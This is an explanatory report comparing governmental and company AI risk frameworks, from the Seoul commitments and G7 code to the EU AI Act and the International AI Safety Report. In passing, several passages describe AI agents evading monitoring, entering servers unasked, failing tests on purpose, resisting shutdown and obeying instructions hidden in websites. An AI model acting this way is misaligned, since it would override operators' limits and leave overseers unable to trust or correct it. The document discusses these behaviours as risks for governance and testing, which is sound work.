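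Limiting the test to non-state actors also spared signatories from discussing whether one another's laboratories might use a frontier model. The ministers affirmed the conventions "in accordance with each state's obligations", wording that accommodated Israel, which signed the Seoul statement but is a party to neither convention. Because the test excludes states, a frontier model's usefulness to a government designing a biological weapon would not count as a severe risk under paragraph 1.3, even though that government might be breaking a treaty.

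### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were voluntary but more concrete than the ministers' statement. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the original signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

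Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, each company also promised to:

- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
- explain how it chose these thresholds, with input from trusted actors such as its home government where appropriate
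- monitor how close its models come to crossing them
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below them

The ministers used "severe" to describe how large a risk would be without safeguards, while the companies had to decide which risks were "intolerable", meaning they would refuse to run them. A company can accept that its model would be severely dangerous without safeguards and still sell it, because it trusts the safeguards. In the UK government's announcement, Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. Until the countries had done so, each company was judging its own products against its own standard.

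The companies agreed to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" but did not sort risks by intent. Each company would name the dangers in its own framework. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already described the basic idea, which was to set thresholds in advance and be ready to pause. Anthropic had published its own policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments. The Seoul commitments added more companies and a deadline.

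Many of the companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve developers' frameworks at the end of 2025, scoring each on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compared companies at about the same time, found no public framework for some of them.

### How two companies divide the risks

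Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides severe risks much as the ministers did. Under misuse, the company sets thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other half covers misalignment and a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research.

This affects when the company checks a model. For misuse, safeguards must pass review before the company releases the model to outside users, who are the main threat. For misalignment, the company also reviews "high-risk internal deployments", because a model could evade oversight inside Google before its release.

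Google DeepMind also considers propensity when assessing misalignment risk. Its first misalignment threshold concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out relevant details of its surroundings. The company can still accept the risk from a model that reaches this threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that significant harm would require. Misuse has no equivalent exception, because a customer who knows how to get past a model's training can misuse it even if it is otherwise well behaved.

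Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, so the policy is closer to the Seoul statement on misuse than DeepMind's framework is. The weapons thresholds depend only on capability. The first concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the second concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

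For misaligned systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage with irreversible, catastrophic consequences. It expects the argument to include both evidence that a model cannot sabotage work unnoticed and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive or manipulate.

Neither company fully separates misuse from misalignment. Anthropic's misalignment threshold includes systems that someone directs towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". It would therefore cover a model that an employee secretly trained to corrupt its successors, even though a person intended the harm. Both companies also treat automated AI research as a danger that could worsen both misuse and misalignment. At that capability level, Anthropic recommends controls on malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The Seoul statement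 focuses on weapons and models that evade human oversight, and hardly addresses misuse by insiders.

OpenAI has since applied a severe-risk threshold to cyber capabilities, a danger that the ministers in Seoul had not mentioned. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, says that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. The company reached this conclusion under its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

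### What happened to the shared thresholds

The ministers planned to identify severe-risk thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is a much weaker commitment than the UK government and Computer Weekly described. The government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and Computer Weekly used the term "red lines" in its headline.

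The Paris summit did not produce the thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January 2025 and noted that it contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. The final statement contained no thresholds either. That June, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) was still asking what risk tiers should be based on and how to develop them.

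By late 2026, governments have still not agreed on a common threshold. Companies have their own, and these do not match, even for the weapons that the ministers singled out:

| Company | Who gets help | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | They can create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
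| Anthropic | People with basic technical training | No baseline given | Weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

The companies also differ on how severe a harm must be. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In its scaling policy, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and handles statutory definitions in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold while remaining well below another's.

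Legislators have turned some of what companies volunteered in Seoul into a legal duty in some places, but companies still make much of the decision about where to draw the line. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to comply with the Californian and European rules.

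The lack of a shared threshold has also weakened the companies' strongest promise. As GovAI explains, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, that commitment has depended on what its rivals do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about misuse, that releasing a model probably adds little risk if comparable models are already available with few safeguards.

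For a single company this is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is on sale. But if every company reasons this way, the whole industry can cross a threshold together. It is also hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks they could not contain, which stated no exception for competition. A company could reply that the commitments let it define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and that rivals' models are one, but that reading would leave very little of the promise.

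A common threshold for all developers would deal with much of this problem, because a company that stopped there could expect its competitors to stop too. Anthropic now recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

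## The G7 code of conduct and the EU's AI law

Companies promised in Seoul to set limits on risk and to judge their own models against them. A public authority in the European Union can now check that work and fine a company that neglects it. EU lawmakers took much of their list of dangers from two non-binding diplomatic texts, the Bletchley Declaration and a code of conduct that the G7 had published two days before it.

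### Seven risks in the G7 code

The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies, including the United States, Japan and Germany. In May 2023, its leaders launched the Hiroshima Process to agree on an approach to generative AI. One result was the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, dated 30 October, which lists eleven voluntary actions for developers.

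The first action is to test systems, before and after release, for risks "whether accidental or intentional". The G7 then listed seven risks for developers to watch for, but did not sort them by intent. Most do not presuppose a bad actor:

| Risk in the G7 code | Does it presuppose a bad actor? |
|---|---|
| CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons | Yes, in the example given, since someone has to want the weapon |
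| Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Usually, though an agent could also use them unasked |
| Risks to health and safety, including from systems that control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure | No |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No |
| Harm to people and society, such as bias or breaches of data protection law | No |
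| Threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation or harm to privacy | Disinformation does, but harm to privacy does not |
| A chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community | No |

The G7 added that offensive cyber capabilities can have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network can be used by the hospital's security team or by a criminal gang, so a developer cannot assess this risk by looking at capability alone.

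Under a later action, developers should share information about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". An unintended capability is different from an unintended harm. A company might deliberately train a model to find vulnerabilities without wanting anyone to be attacked. It might also discover that a model has an ability nobody planned, which a criminal then deliberately uses to cause harm.

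The G7 left each country free to carry out the actions in its own way and promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD.

### How the wording entered EU law

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Like other EU laws, it opens with recitals, which explain the rules' purpose and help courts interpret them but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 110 lists the dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

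The list has eight items. The first is the Bletchley phrase about misuse and control, word for word. The other seven are the G7's risks in their original order, with small edits:

| Subject | Diplomatic text | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and control | Bletchley: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | Same words |
| CBRN | G7: lower barriers to entry, "including for non-state actors" | No mention of non-state actors |
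| Cyber | G7: offensive capabilities, with a note on defensive uses | No mention of defensive uses |
| Tools and infrastructure | G7: an example of risks to health and safety | Same example, as a risk of its own |
| Self-replication | G7: models "making copies of themselves" or training other models | Same words |
| Bias | G7: bias, discrimination and breaches of law, including on privacy | Bias and discrimination only |
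| Democratic values | G7: disinformation and harm to privacy | Nearly the same words |
| Chain reactions | G7: effects on "up to an entire city" | Same words |

The G7 left out a comma after "design" in "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", and EU lawmakers copied the mistake. They also introduced an error in the cyber item, which refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery" because someone dropped a word when shortening the G7's sentence.

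The EU's omission of non-state actors changes the emphasis more than the scope, because the G7 had named them only as an example, after the word "including". The omission looks more significant beside the Seoul statement, whose misuse test excludes governments.

Moving the Bletchley phrase had a larger effect. In the declaration, misuse and issues of control were the two sources of substantial risk. In the recital, they make up one item in a list that treats biological weapons and cyberattacks as separate dangers. These categories overlap, since most of the feared biological attacks would be misuse. The overlap has little legal effect, however, because lawmakers attached no separate duty to misuse or to issues of control.

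The recital's preceding sentence describes misuse differently, listing "conditions of misuse" among the factors that influence a risk, along with a model's reliability, its autonomy, its access to tools and the ease of removing its guardrails. The recital opens with "major accidents" and disruptions of critical sectors, without mentioning intent or control. The agent that burns out a power line fits these words well, although it did not fit Bletchley's "issues of control".

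### What the AI Act requires

In EU law, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page quotes the definition, which has three main conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
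- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on a model and their customers.

None of these conditions depends on intent. The second includes harm that has not yet happened if it is reasonably foreseeable. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that only a criminal would cause the harm or that the harm would be accidental.

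The first condition excludes risks that weaker models also pose, such as invented drug doses and much everyday bias, because these are hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. Other parts of the Act cover software that helps decide on jobs and loans. Critics of the Bletchley summit wanted governments to address the kind of harm such software can cause. Lawmakers have since postponed those rules to December 2027, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

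Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists four extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor and report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Under *Article 55*, the duty to assess risks covers a model's development as well as its release and use. Covering development is particularly useful for loss of control, which can happen inside the company before release.

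### Four named risks

Article 55 is short and does not specify how thorough an assessment has to be. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a more detailed code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model covered by Article 55 has to assess.

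The first covers CBRN "attacks or accidents". The Bletchley and Seoul statements dealt with these dangers almost entirely as weapons risks, but the code would also cover an accident in which a biologist follows a model's faulty instructions and releases a pathogen.

Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is looser than the strict sense of the term. The hospital agent fits this definition fairly well, because its operator could not reliably direct it, even if switching it off was easy. One break-in would not be a systemic risk, but a tendency to break in might be if thousands of agents shared it.

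The definition also leaves out the Bletchley Declaration's word "unintended". If someone instructs a model to resist being shut down, the result is misuse under the declaration, but under the code it can also be loss of control.

Cyber offence is closer to ordinary misuse. Its definition covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by making them easier for malicious actors to carry out, and does not mention accidents.

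Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. "Strategic" suggests that someone has a purpose, so a chatbot that leads lonely users into false beliefs because its training rewarded flattery would probably fall outside the definition, even if it had many users.

The G7's other risks have smaller roles in the code. Self-replication is one possible cause of loss of control. Companies are to consider a model's tendency towards bias, and a risk's potential to set off a chain reaction counts towards treating it as systemic.

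### Where the risks come from

Samwald and colleagues also listed possible sources of risk, in three groups. Intent is a minor item in this part of the code.

Capabilities include hacking, deceiving people, working autonomously and evading human oversight. Propensities include misalignment, bias, unreliability and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. Lawlessness fits the hospital agent well, because an evaluator can ask whether the agent did something that would be illegal for an employee without deciding whether software can be malicious.

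The third group covers how a company deploys a model and the conditions in which it is used, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the number and motivation of malicious actors. It also includes "inappropriate use", such as using a model for a job that does not match its abilities. The clinic that relies on a general chatbot for drug doses is an example.

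The code's security rules combine deliberate and accidental harm even more freely. Its definition of "insider threats" includes industrial spies, disgruntled staff, models that copy themselves out of the company, and accidental leaks.

### What a provider must do

A company that signs the code goes through the same steps for each of the four risks, whether or not anyone would intend the harm:

1. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen, and gather information from outside the company, such as past incidents.
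2. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. In most cases, independent evaluators must test it too.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the model with measurable risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. The company defines the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the company must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess it again.
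6. Report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and keep monitoring the model after release.

Companies still decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, because the EU did not set the severe-risk thresholds that governments failed to agree on after Seoul. But they must now justify their decisions to a regulator in a detailed report, with test results and random samples of the model's outputs.

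Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

Both hospital break-ins would have the same reporting deadline. The company does not have to include a root cause analysis in its first report, so it can file before it knows whether a criminal ordered the break-in or the agent acted unasked. This is sensible because the hospital needs help either way, and working out what an agent was told to do can take weeks.

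### One model, two assessments

Suppose a company plans to release a model that writes software and can run as an agent. For cyber offence, its scenario is a gang with little expertise that attacks hospitals in several countries. For loss of control, it is an agent that gets around its monitoring during routine work and keeps running when its operator tries to stop it. Some of the evidence serves both assessments:

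| Evidence | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Success at taking over a practice network when told to | Yes | Yes, since a model could use the same skills to escape its limits |
| Signs that the model fails tests on purpose | Yes, since its scores may be too low | Yes, and also as evidence of deception |
| How much the model helps inexperienced hackers | Yes | No |
| How easily users get past its refusals | Yes | Hardly |
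| The number and motives of likely attackers | Yes | No |
| How often an agent enters systems unasked | Hardly | Yes |
| Whether the model resists correction or shutdown | No | Yes |

In the first test, evaluators remove the model's safeguards and tell it to take over a practice network. It succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. This raises the company's estimate of both risks.

Next, the evaluators ask an agent 500 times to move some files, with its usual safeguards and tools. In six runs, it finds a password and uses it to enter a server unrelated to the job. These runs matter a great deal for assessing loss of control but add almost nothing to the assessment of cyber offence, because the gang would have told the model to break in.

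The two tests need different conditions, and the code requires both. In the first test, evaluators have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so they remove its safeguards. In the second, they have to match the way customers are likely to use it.

If the model had failed all 20 attempts on the practice network, the company could worry somewhat less about cyber offence. Those failures would be less reassuring about loss of control, because a model can also evade oversight without hacking, by misleading people.

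The safeguards differ as well. Offering hacking functions only to vetted security firms would hinder the gang but would not prevent break-ins like the six in the second test. Limiting what the agent can access would help prevent those, but would do little against a gang that runs its own agent with wider access. Monitoring for intrusions could catch both.

The code leaves each company to match safeguards to risks. Its examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests and releasing it in stages, form a single list for all risks. This flexibility is useful when methods change quickly, but a company could build strong defences against misuse and present them as an answer to loss of control, and the AI Office would have to notice the mismatch.

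### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

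The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI law allows the European Commission to fine a company that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The intent that matters is the company's intent towards its own duties, so a company that carelessly skips its loss-of-control tests risks a fine even if it meant no harm. If a criminal misuses a model that the company assessed and protected properly, the harm alone does not show that the company broke the law.

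On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The Commission has also reportedly questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about agents that broke out of test environments.

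Staffing may limit what the office can do, because its staff have to judge the quality of the tests in each provider's report, which could contain hundreds of results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. In a 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Safety unit, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same team.

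### Who has signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nine of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments have signed all or part of the code. The seven that have not signed include Meta, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai.

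Meta refused to sign the code because it thought the code restricted innovation, and it declared that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta must still obey the Act. *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing therefore gives a company a known way to meet its duties, but Samwald and colleagues acknowledged in the code itself that a signature does not prove compliance.

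The safety and security chapter applies to far fewer companies than are on the list of signatories. The chairs assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. However, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier.

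### Could a fixed list miss new risks?

Experts drew up the list of four named risks in 2025, based on governments' concerns in 2023. A company could test carefully for all four and still miss a danger not on the list. Such a list may also do more harm in a code linked to a law than in a declaration, because companies tend to spend their safety budgets on whatever the regulator will check.

Samwald and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring signatories to identify other systemic risks too. A company has to start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then has to consider incidents, near misses, information from the AI Office and what it knows about similar models. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare.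 The company would consider the risk from the power-grid agent at this stage, but could still decide that it was not specific to the most advanced models.

When enforcement began, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks, which suggests that the European Commission does not regard the list as complete either.

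The duty answers the objection well in principle, but it is weaker than the rules for the four named risks. A company must set measurable tiers for those four, but it can use other criteria for a risk it has identified itself if tiers are unsuitable. Companies also have an incentive to find few such risks, since each one means more tests and paperwork. The main check is that a company must describe its search in the report to the AI Office, which can ask why an obvious danger is missing.

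The chairs did not expect this duty to be enough by itself. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would come in the summer of 2027.

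## The International AI Safety Report's three categories

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Université de Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks cover harm that can occur even when nobody misuses an AI system and it works as it should, which neither of the Bletchley Declaration's two categories covers. The report had full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and follows the science more closely than the EU's code of practice, whose four named risks date from 2025.

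### Who writes the report

An interim version of the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park appeared in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributing experts. The team then published two shorter updates, *First key update* (2025) on capabilities in October and *Second key update* (2025) on safeguards in November. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the second edition to 3 February 2026 and mentions over 100 experts.

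Governments have less say over this report than over a declaration. For the second edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers decided what to include. Bengio and colleagues could therefore write plainly that a misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown, a subject on which the Bletchley drafters had softened their wording. However, no government has agreed to the report's classification, and the report recommends no policies. The United States nominated a panel member in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list, which otherwise names the same countries.

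### The categories in the 2026 edition

| Category | Definition | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm" | Criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | "AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways" | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Risks that "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy" | Labour markets, human autonomy |

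"Criminal content" includes cloned voices that trick people into sending money, and sexual images of people who never consented to them.

Malfunctions are a much broader category than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control". The category includes the power-grid agent that burns out a transmission line, a chatbot that invents a drug dose, and the agent that broke into the hospital's network. The hospital agent is an odd fit. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only in the strict sense and treat today's unintended behaviour as a problem of reliability, so the agent counts as unreliable even though it was good at breaking in.

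The International AI Safety Report defines a malfunction in its glossary as an AI system's failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user". The word "or" makes this definition a problem when the developer and user want different things. If a criminal tricks a model into writing malicious code, the model does what its user intended and what its developer tried to prevent. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is both a malfunction and malicious use.

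The authors say openly that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and some topics do cross the lines:

- The section on manipulation comes under malicious use, but it also covers companion apps whose developers optimised them to keep users engaged. Such apps can make people dependent on them although nobody meant any harm.
- The section on reliability describes attackers who hide instructions in a website so that a visiting agent obeys them instead of its user. The agent fails because someone wanted it to.
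- The section on loss of control includes people who direct a system to escape human control, whether from malice or because they have grown attached to it and want it to be free. They act deliberately, although the topic comes under malfunctions.

This causes few problems in a scientific report, where a cross-reference is enough, but it would matter more in a law that attached different duties to each category.

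### Harm from systems that work

The section on human autonomy illustrates why two categories are too few. Autonomy here means being able to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, which depends partly on one's skills. In one clinical study, doctors used AI to help find tumours. Three months later, their ability to find tumours without it had fallen by about 6%.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples buys such a tool. The tool is accurate, and the doctors use it as the manufacturer recommends. Then a network outage makes it unavailable for a week, and they miss a tumour they would have caught before they had it. This harm comes from neither misuse nor malfunction. One study cannot show how common or lasting the effect is, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research.

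Similarly, an employer that replaces junior staff with AI is using the product as intended, and the social problem comes from many employers doing so at once. The evidence on employment was mixed when the second edition came out. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

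The International AI Safety Report distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions. It classifies the active kind as a malfunction but discusses scenarios like the passive kind under human autonomy, because every system involved might be working as intended.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

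The International AI Safety Report and EU law define "systemic risk" in nearly opposite ways. In EU law, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The report's glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

A terrorist's use of a frontier model to develop a pathogen is a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the International AI Safety Report. Widespread job losses are a systemic risk in the report but not one of the four risks named in the EU's code. A company might have to consider them under the code's general heading of risks to society, but only if it found that risk specific to the most advanced models. Bengio worked on both texts, and his team added a footnote about the difference. A reader who misses the footnote could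 easily conclude that AI companies must assess their effect on employment before releasing a model in Europe.

### What the second edition left out

The three categories stayed the same between editions, but their contents did not:

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | The same four topics, with new titles |
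| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, copyright | Labour markets, human autonomy |

The number of topics fell from 13 to eight. Malicious use lost none and now makes up half the list, while systemic risks went from six topics to two, one of them new. Malicious use takes up a larger share because the report's scope changed, not because deliberate harm had become more important.

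Some of the missing material appears elsewhere in the second edition. Open-weight models, which the first edition discussed in its chapter on risks, are now in the chapter on risk management. That chapter also explains how a fault in one popular model can spread to every product built on it, which Bengio had previously listed as a systemic risk. The second edition mentions copyright mainly as a possible reason why companies withhold information about their training data.

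Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially useful there because so much is uncertain. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which treated frontier risks separately from bias and privacy. The report's first edition covered these subjects together, and the second largely separated them again.

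The criterion does not explain every choice. The report still covers fake sexual images, although many tools for making them are cheap or free and need no technical skill, so the danger no longer depends on frontier AI. Bias in the most advanced models no longer has its own section. The International AI Safety Report also gives a more convincing reason for its choices, which is that it was meant to complement broader assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs.

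That panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists its seven domains, which include environmental implications and human rights. Bias and privacy would fit under human rights, but copyright does not obviously fit any of the seven. Dividing the work this way is sensible for busy scientists but riskier for a government that treats the safety report as a complete list of concerns, which that report warns against.

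### The argument for looking at structure

Researchers had called for looking beyond misuse and accidents years before the report was published. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both ideas direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, when someone misuses the technology or a system does something unintended. Policymakers then concentrate on that step by restricting access, punishing offenders or asking engineers to be more careful.

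Changing one person's behavior, which these remedies depend on, often would not reduce the danger much because the next person in the same position faces the same pressures. The two compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. They call such pressures "structure", and the risks that come from them are now known as structural risks.

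AI and the situation people are in can each affect the other. AI can change that situation by, for example, helping a country track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. The second country may then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could follow even if nobody used an AI weapon and no AI system failed.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with an early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. That would make the crash an ordinary accident, and the remedy would be better vision.

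Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers worried that braking too readily would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

So better vision would not have saved the victim. More cautious engineers might have, but they would have faced the same pressure from rivals and the chief executive. Requiring every company to test with a working emergency brake would have relieved some of that pressure, because no company could then gain a smoother ride by disabling the brake.

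Calling the Uber case "structural" need not excuse the company, because a court can hold it responsible while a legislature changes the incentives for the whole industry. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, objected that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His concern is fair, and the Uber engineers did make a bad decision.

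The Uber crash also shows why structure makes a poor category. It was an accident with structural causes, and many cases of misuse have structural causes too. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have "vague boundaries". Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for structure to be considered as an additional perspective, which can apply to any harm.

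The report's systemic risks cover only part of what they had in mind. They mentioned monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy as social effects of AI. The 2025 edition had a section on each, but the 2026 edition keeps only the one on jobs. Neither edition has a section on nuclear deterrence. The 2026 edition discusses competition that pushes companies to cut corners on safety, but treats it as an obstacle to managing risks rather than a risk itself.

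### Is structural harm too diffuse for a declaration?

A diplomat could accept this argument and still see no use for it in a declaration. Governments can condemn people who build biological weapons, or ask companies to test for a known fault, but it is much harder to say who should do what about a gradual loss of medical skills.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that shared international norms require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and a credible way to punish violations. Effects on employment lack a common definition because economists still disagree about how large they will be.

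However, the two also cite treaties that did deal with structural problems. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer from chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that worked as intended. The harm was extremely diffuse and affected the whole planet, but governments could act because a short list of chemicals was responsible and they could count how many tonnes each country produced. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, partly because each side's shield would have encouraged the other to build more missiles. They could count launchers, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

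How widely the harm is spread therefore matters less than whether governments can measure and limit something near its cause. They probably can in the race between AI developers, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and governments could ask all of them to pass the same tests before release. As with a common severe-risk threshold, no company would then fall behind by being the only one to slow down.

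Dependence on a few models also looks manageable. For example, a health ministry can count how many hospitals rely on the same model and require them to have a backup.

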